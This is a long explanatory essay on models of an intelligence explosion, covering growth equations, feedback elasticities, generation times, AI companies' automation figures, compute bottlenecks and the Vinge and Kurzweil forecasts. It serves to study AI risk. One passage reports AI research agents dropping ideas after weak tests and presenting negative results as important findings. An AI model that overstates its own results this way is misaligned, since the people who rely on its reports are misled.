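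Growth is therefore singular in this model if λ is greater than β, so that the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of their work. In the example r is 1.25. Each time efficiency doubles, the extra labour multiplies progress by 1.68 and the greater difficulty divides it by 1.41, so the percentage growth rate rises by about 19 per cent. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.75, the rate would fall by 16 per cent instead.

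Some papers use the letter r for a different quantity. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) define it as λ divided by β, which is 1.5 in the example where the exponent is 1.25. This ratio and the exponent are both above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so the threshold is the same. But using 1.5 instead of 1.25 in Moravec's formula would wrongly give infinity after two years rather than four.

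Ord points out that this derivation describes a "labour explosion", because A is not intelligence and the researchers become more numerous but never cleverer. He thinks this may make the model a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. After finishing his paper, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would be far more than n times as productive in science, because its parts could share ideas much more fully than people can in conversation. If so, λ could be above 1 for a large machine even though it is below 1 for a crowd of people. This is plausible, but he offered no measurements.

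#### Exponents that change

The derivation also assumes that λ and β are constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop this assumption and treat AI research as a network of feedback loops. Better software makes further improvements easier or harder to find, and also makes AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. In the example, the first loop contributes 0.5 and the second 0.75, for the same total of 1.25.

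If the total is above 1, progress speeds up even with a constant number of human researchers and constant computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger condition than Good's.

The total may also fall as AI improves. If the systems write excellent code but have poor judgement about which experiments to run, people may have to make those decisions, and better code will then help less and less. A shortage of computing power or data could have the same effect. The total might be above 1 for two years and then fall below it, which would produce a spurt of growth, perhaps a very large one, but no asymptote.

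### Between exponential and singular growth

The squaring quantity in the first table outgrows every exponential without becoming infinite. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A log A, the percentage growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling, so successive doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so capability never reaches infinity.

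Moravec found this case in 2003. Multiplying by a further logarithm, the log of log A, makes growth faster still but does not produce an asymptote, while squaring the last logarithm does. Sandberg reports that in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil preferred the A log A form and justified it by the value of a network. Doubling the users doubles the number of people the network serves, but each of them gains only a little from the added users. Ord applies the same reasoning to AI researchers who benefit slightly from having more colleagues.

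The range of equations that produce growth between exponential and singular is still narrow. A small amount of duplication, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, would move growth out of it. If the equations were all that mattered, this kind of growth would be little more than a curiosity.

### Why the length of the loop matters

The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. He compares the cycle to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Such short steps hardly matter, but a step in AI research may take months or years.

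If the generation time is fixed, singular growth is impossible, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. For example, a capability that starts at 2 and squares itself every six months reaches a 309-digit number after five years, or ten generations, but it is still finite. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as a week. Li and colleagues reach the same result with equations in which improvements take effect after a fixed delay. Growth can then be far faster than exponential, but it does not reach infinity, however short the delay.

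Ord then proves a theorem about loops whose length can change. Growth is singular if two conditions hold, and only then:

- The generation times have a finite sum. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains have no finite sum, so capability eventually passes every level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

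Capability passes every finite level by a certain date if infinitely many generations finish by then and their gains add up without limit. Both conditions are necessary. If the gains add up to only 20 points, capability rises by no more than 20 points, however quickly the generations follow one another. And if only finitely many generations finish by any given date, capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

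Take the machine from the previous section that starts at 100 and gains 10 points in each generation. If every generation takes the same time, its growth is linear. But if the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into a year, and growth is singular. The capability that squares itself every six months gains far more in each generation, but its growth is not singular.

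The example also shows why practical conclusions from the theorem need care. By the twenty-fifth generation, the first machine would have to design, build and test its successor in less than a second, yet its score would be only 350. Any realistic minimum on the generation time would stop the singular process long before it became impressive, while the other process would reach astronomical levels within a few years. Growth is classed as singular by its behavior in the limit, but its danger or usefulness depends on how far it gets before something interferes. Ord acknowledges that his classification relies on an infinite range that the real world may not provide.

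He does give good reasons to doubt that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if it stayed the same itself. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. AI could shorten all of these loops, but each seems likely to have some minimum length, partly because results need checking. Li and colleagues mention that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026, and that three were removed a day later because of a sign error.

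### What growth rates can reveal

Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability will be about 310 times its starting level after a year and will remain finite at every later date. Anyone who assumed a power law would instead conclude from the same three months that an asymptote was coming.

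Falling growth rates don't prove safety either. Whether growth becomes singular depends on the process's whole future course, and progress that is slow at one stage can speed up later. Ord therefore treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for a coming asymptote, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also want to know how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

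The doubling time is much easier to measure than the generation time, but it is a poor substitute. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the improvement factor grows with each generation, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays at six months, in which case growth is super-exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time.

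Even if a process is singular and its equation is known, chance can make the date uncertain. Li and colleagues study a model in which improvements arrive at random, on average more often as capability rises. The randomness spreads out the possible dates but does not change the threshold between explosion and no explosion. Their example has an exponent of 1.39 and an initial doubling time of about four and a half months. Without randomness, the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If each improvement adds 1 per cent to capability, the date has a standard deviation of less than a month. If each improvement doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the standard deviation is about seven.

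The forecast's uncertainty also doesn't shrink relative to the remaining wait as the date approaches. When the expected wait in the second case is down to 19 days, the standard deviation is still about seven days. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts of AI development. Their main model lets the waiting times shrink towards zero, which real generation times probably can't do.

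### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

It is hard to say whether chess programs improve linearly or exponentially, because the answer depends on whether progress is measured on an ordinary scale or a logarithmic one. This choice matters less for singular growth, because if a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore finds that many reasonable measures agree on whether growth is singular, even if they disagree on whether it is super-exponential.

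However, whether progress reaches infinity can depend on how it is measured. A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by two percentage points a year will reach 100 per cent after five years. Its average number of tasks per mistake starts at 10, rises to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 over the next four years, and becomes infinite in year 5. These values are five times those of the singular curve in the first table, but the system has only improved at a constant rate until it stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks.

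Ord compares this with an episode in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates, and that only the one at the centre could not be removed by changing them.

His warning applies to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is based on how long a person would take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete. Ord thinks it behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, however long the task. The system might still be bad at learning from few examples, or at harder tasks than those in the test. Measures of efficiency have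 a similar weakness, because even unlimited computing power might not teach a system to do well at tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate its answers.

### Ceilings and phases

Capability may also have a ceiling, and Ord lists several possibilities. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Below that is the limit on how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support. Particular kinds of hardware, such as silicon chips, and of software, such as neural networks, may have lower limits. A lack of training data could hold a system back in some fields. The first system in the chain may also pass defects on to its successors, stopping progress before it reaches any of these limits.

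Given Ord's list of limits, two intelligence explosions that began with different systems might end at very different levels, and neither need end near the highest possible one. So it seems unsafe to assume, as people sometimes do, that only the first limit matters, and then to treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

Ord combines a ceiling on capability with a minimum generation time in a sequence he finds plausible. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first, provided that each generation still improves on the last by the same percentage. Then capability approaches its ceiling and levels off. The version of Solomonoff's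 model with a three-month minimum covers the middle two phases, changing from super-exponential to exponential growth at month 45.

In this sequence, a singular equation might describe the second phase very well and still be wrong about everything after it. The sequence is itself an idealisation that reduces capability to one number and assumes that AI systems keep working on their successors throughout. Sandberg mentions the criticism that Moravec's and Kurzweil's models ignore competition, coordination and the allocation of resources, and this criticism applies here too. A company might move its computers from research to paying customers, or a government might order a pause, and no choice of r or generation time represents such decisions.

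According to a summary of his July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because AI could make research dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve of progress. If everything happened ten times sooner, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

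## Whether AI research is speeding itself up: the AI companies in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, so researchers can test Good's loop against records as well as thought experiments. Hardly anyone disputes that such a loop exists, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips. The open question is whether the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without extra staff or computing power.

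### What the companies report

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from the companies themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their figures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. It also reports that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 per cent early in the year.

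*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how Anthropic calculated the 26 per cent. The company divided the work on its models into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. But it published only the totals, and without the list of tasks and the individual ratings, nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure or produce a comparable one for another company.

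Even if the figure is right, it does not directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work and the rest took as long as before, the staff would finish a year's work in about nine months, making research about a third faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

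The figures for code need the same caution. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if a researcher spent two days of a five-day week writing code, and AI reduced this to nothing, the rest of the work would still take three days, so the researcher would be 1.67 times as fast however many lines the AI wrote.

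Some companies and researchers have asked people how much AI helps them. Anthropic staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity in a survey reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card describes a model's abilities and risks). METR surveyed a wider group of technical workers and got answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Both surveys record what people believe about their own work, which is hard to verify. As recently as 2025, a study by Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced software developers less productive.

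OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much it uses AI. It said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds this use worth the computing power, but it doesn't show how much faster its research now goes. OpenAI also said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this contribution.

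In the companies' own tests, reported in recent system cards, AI systems generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours to work on them, but solved few of the harder debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### METR's time horizons

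METR, which is independent of the AI companies, tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but about every 131 days counting only from 2023. The uncertainty ranges, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, do not overlap, so the acceleration is probably real. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

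This is good evidence that AI systems are improving quickly at software and research tasks, but weak evidence that they are speeding up their own development. The companies were also buying far more computing power and hiring many more people. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms account for only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. People did most of the work on those algorithms, and OpenAI's staff was growing about 2.3-fold a year.

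The measure also has an upper limit, because no set of tasks can measure a time horizon much longer than its longest task. Tadepalli's data include 96 of METR's tasks, whose lengths come from timed attempts by skilled professionals, so longer tasks take longer to time. As AI systems approach the limit, METR's results will become less informative when people most want to know whether progress is accelerating.

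### Working out whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, who set out the feedback loops described in the previous section, also tried to measure them. They reduce the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to the product of three elasticities, which must be greater than 1.

| Elasticity | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | How much algorithms improve when research effort grows | about 1 |
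| Response of research to capability | How much research effort grows when AI systems become more capable | unknown |
| Response of capability to algorithms | How much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve | about 6.5 |

They measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a system to a given level, so a method that needs half as much is twice as efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Because the index behaves like a logarithm, they count each extra point as the same proportional gain.

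The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper puts both at about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. The value of 6.5 comes from comparing existing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more computing power.

The one unknown elasticity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the index rises by about 4.5 points. Because the return to research is 1, research effort must also double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. Each of the 4.5 points must therefore add about 15 per cent to research effort (nearer 17 per cent if one compounds the gains). If each point adds more, progress accelerates, and if it adds less, progress slows unless the company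 brings in more people or computers.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If research had become four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, each point would have added about 9 per cent to productivity, and the three elasticities would multiply to about 0.56. For their product to reach 1, research would have had to become almost twelve times as productive.

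Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that research output rises by less than people's productivity does, because research also needs computing power. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added only about 4 per cent. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

#### How firm the result is

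The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest point may have been worth more than the first. As Cunningham and colleagues say, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The best test would measure the effect of a single recent step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has published such a measurement.

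The return to research is also less certain than a value of 1 suggests. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for the first stage of training. A later estimate for the same stage is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, and a 2026 estimate that covers all stages is tenfold. With everything else the same, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.47 if growth is 2.5-fold and about 1.2, which is above the threshold, if it is tenfold. People who accept the staff survey could therefore still disagree about whether the loop sustains itself.

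Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the unknown elasticity from research budgets. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research spending that goes on running AI systems shows how much those systems contribute. The method multiplies this share by a factor for how much a more capable system is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies imply a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would need to spend just over half its research budget on running AI systems before the loop sustained itself, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short. These factors are out of date, and no company publishes the share, but the method suggests the threshold is quite high.

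A company's own figures could also leave out part of the loop, because one company's discoveries often help the others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which shared improvements make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even though no single organisation's research is. If this is right, a result below the threshold at Anthropic would not show that the industry as a whole is below it.

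### Estimates of the return to research

Before the companies published such figures, most researchers asked the easier question of whether progress would accelerate if AI systems had already taken over all AI research. The answer depends on whether the ratio λ/β from the previous section is above 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles.

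In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modeled in more detail how much progress would speed up at first and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Both papers rely heavily on earlier estimates of how research effort turns into progress.

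Tadepalli compares these with two other sources. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, where programs have improved for decades and the records are good. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied several areas of AI and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each. Unlike the others, Tadepalli's own estimate mainly concerns the cost of running AI systems rather than training them. The running cost determines how many automated researchers a company can afford.

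| Source | Area | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

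Most of the central estimates are above the threshold of 1, but nearly all the ranges include it. Only the range for language models lies entirely above it, with its low end just over 1.

The figures could also be wrong in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that they come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. Some discoveries, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help large systems much more than small ones. Part of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas may therefore have depended on bigger computers, in which case the return with a fixed stock of computers would be lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and including them would raise the return. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort and could bias the result either way.

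Small differences in the return greatly change the predictions. Chan and colleagues take average values from Ho and Whitfill, suppose that AI has automated all the research, and start with efficiency doubling in 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. Less than two months later, progress in the model becomes infinitely fast, and it is hard to know how long before that the equations stop being a good guide. With a return slightly below 1, the same equations predict that progress would slow down.

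### More researchers or better ones

These models generally treat research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the best researchers in the field, which is hard to believe. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

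For acceleration to sustain itself, AI must learn to do more tasks and become cheaper to run, and both must happen quickly enough. If AI becomes cheaper but some tasks still need people, those tasks limit how fast research can go. The company has to spread the same computers over more work if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming cheaper to run.

The result for the efficiency condition is close. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a logarithmic scale), while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives the 1.07 in the table.

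For capability, Tadepalli needed the share of research that AI can do. Nobody outside the companies can observe this, so he estimated its growth from METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, and the split of research time between short and long tasks is known, the growth in the share can be calculated from the growth in the time horizon. On his central assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, which is above 1, although the range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below it.

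This seems to be the weakest part of his calculation. It depends on the assumptions that a research task's length determines how hard it is for AI, and that tasks much longer than those in METR's tests follow the same pattern. A person might need only an hour to decide which of two research directions to drop, but an AI system might still decide badly.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, only the capability condition held, so slow gains in efficiency prevented the acceleration. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.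 Learning this growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model would.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers. They would also need computing power for their experiments, and if it were scarce, millions of them might spend most of their time waiting for it.

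In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so if companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have shifted strongly towards computing power. A software-only explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1 and very unlikely if it is below 1.

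They got opposite answers from two models. In the first, progress depends on the total computing power available for research, and the elasticity is 2.58. In the second, it depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, which have become more expensive to run as those models have grown. The elasticity is then about zero, which would mean that cleverer researchers make no extra progress without extra experiments.

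The data do not show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That assumption is a serious problem for the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The two estimates may count different things, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about how the companies use their computers.

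In a summary of their paper, Eth and Davidson suggest a way round the bottleneck. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both might keep getting faster as AI improves. But the same algorithms also make the largest models more powerful. If useful experiments have to grow with those models, the experiments researchers need will not take less computing power. The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better methods might extend this. But some improvements become apparent only at large scale, and a company that ran only small experiments might miss them.

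If computing power is the bottleneck, companies may be able to buy more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies feedback between several kinds of research and the wider economy. Better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues use this work to show that several feedback loops can together sustain acceleration when none of them could alone. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. These loops would probably be much slower than one that needed only software, because factories and power stations take years to build.

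### Giving AI a whole research question

The models all depend on how well AI can do research, and most tests of this use tasks that a program can score, such as making a small model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, could answer an open research question. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character.

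For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use, computers for experiments and web access. It could not look up the answer because the original papers were not yet public. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, which surprised most of the researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions. Their first ideas resembled the original authors', but they gave up on these after small, unconvincing tests and presented the negative results as important findings. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished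 with more than half their credit unspent.

The agents could also have other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims, even though they needed to redesign the experiments. So they were worse at judging which mistakes mattered and when to start again than at finding mistakes.

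Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software for running agents, and found nearly all the same failings. This makes it less likely that the problem was specific to one model or set-up, although both companies have since released newer models.

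The more important doubt is whether these failings would hold back an AI company. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the companies' progress depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement towards a goal that a computer can score. If most of it comes from steady improvement, AI could speed up its own development while remaining poor at choosing research questions. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in such narrow abilities than in broad ones. It might then end quickly, since some of the things that are easiest to improve have little room for improvement. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can only become twice as fast.

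### What Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others conclude

Chan and colleagues bring most of this evidence together in a September 2026 paper. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This definition requires less than growth to infinity but more than self-sustaining acceleration, which could be gradual.

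They conclude that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible, and that AI is on track to automate most, and perhaps all, AI research within a few years. They think the gains from automation are still below the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent measurement.

Part of their case is that automation could supply many more researchers. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems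 as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's. The number of researchers would also matter less if they all had to share the same computers for experiments.

Chan and colleagues consider five things that could prevent an intelligence explosion. They think diminishing returns probably would not prevent one, although the data are limited. The evidence on computing power is mixed. A shortage of data could matter more in fields such as biology than in AI research, where systems can quickly test whether a change works. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence about processes that take a long time, such as training runs of three months or more. Companies can improve a model after its main training run without starting again, but nobody knows how much improvement this would allow.

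This reading of the evidence is cautious and fair. The authors call for urgent preparation more because so much is at stake than because they are confident an explosion will happen. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. These reports would include the main figures missing from the calculations by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli, and the companies could supply most of them from their own records.

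## The dates: Vinge's 2005 to 2030 and Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Before AI companies kept records of this kind, people mostly estimated the date of the singularity from the falling price of computing. Their dates are for different events, so one can be right even if another is wrong. Good's has already failed, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's window, from 2005 to 2030, is for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of his four routes. Kurzweil's 2029 is for machines that match people, and his 2045 is for a much larger change that he has described in more than one way.

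### The hardware trend behind Vinge's window

Vinge based his prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades. He wrote in his abstract that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He added the explicit window of 2005 to 2030 because Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for the previous thirty years. The fixed end date means that his prediction can turn out wrong, unlike one that is always thirty years away.

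To get a date from a hardware trend, you also need to know how much computing a human brain does. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which experts disagreed widely about this. Most of them accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 nearly matches that range, though he does not say he took it from Moravec's estimate.

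A minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, they would close the smaller gap by about 2007 and the larger one by about 2042, so uncertainty about the brain alone could move the date by thirty-five years.

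Vinge expected self-aware machines to arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain, because he thought the software would take many false starts. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Hardware did not level off then, which removes one reason to doubt his 2005 to 2030 window but doesn't show that the singularity will arrive within it.

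### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) tried to explain why such trends continue. He argued that each stage of an evolutionary process, in which he includes technology, supplies better tools for the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, and the growth rate itself rises. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another and the growth continues.

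His main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy at constant prices. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so Moore's law covers only the last part of the graph. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

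Kurzweil derived this pattern from a model. He assumed that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that computers add to this knowledge in proportion to their power. This gives ordinary exponential growth. He then assumed that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. He calls the result double exponential growth. It has the same form as the A log A equation, so it never becomes infinite.

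His derivation ends with a formula for growth slower than a double exponential, in which the exponent rises with the square of time. But the curve he fitted to the data is a double exponential, with a doubling time that falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

One part of the law is that better computers help engineers design better computers. This is a reason to expect growth, and it should remain true for as long as engineers use computers, but it doesn't determine how fast the growth will be. The dates depend on the doubling times, which are fitted to the graph.

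### The arithmetic behind 2045

In *The Singularity is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created in that year alone to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his calculation, shown in the table.

| Quantity | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
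|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing in a year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Calculations per second bought in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Calculations per second of all human brains | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| New machines compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times |

The multiplication is correct, because a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000. If $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains together, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, a thousand times the computing of all human brains, if people used specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet.

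The figure for human brains assumes ten billion people and 10^16 calculations per second for each. Kurzweil got the 10^16 by scaling up from small parts of the brain. For example, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's image processing. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the part of the retina that does this processing, so the whole brain would need roughly 10^14 instructions per second. Estimates based on other regions were as high as 10^15, and Kurzweil raised this to 10^16 to be cautious.

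Between the two columns, computing per dollar has to rise a billionfold in about thirteen years, which means doubling every five months. Kurzweil said in 2005 that it was doubling about every year, and at that pace the same growth would take thirty years and end in the 2060s. The 2045 date therefore requires the doubling to speed up, and by more than it does on the curve Kurzweil published in 2001. On that curve, computing per dollar still takes eight months to double in 2049, and $1,000 does not buy 10^26 calculations per second until about that year.

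AI Impacts asks why the singularity should occur when the ratio reaches a billion. By Kurzweil's figures, the machines built in a single year of the early 2030s would already match every human brain, and it is unclear why that would not be a profound and disruptive change. Kurzweil replies only that this change would not yet expand human intelligence enough. The billion is therefore a threshold he chose, but if computing really did double every five months, lowering it to a million would bring the date forward by only about four years.

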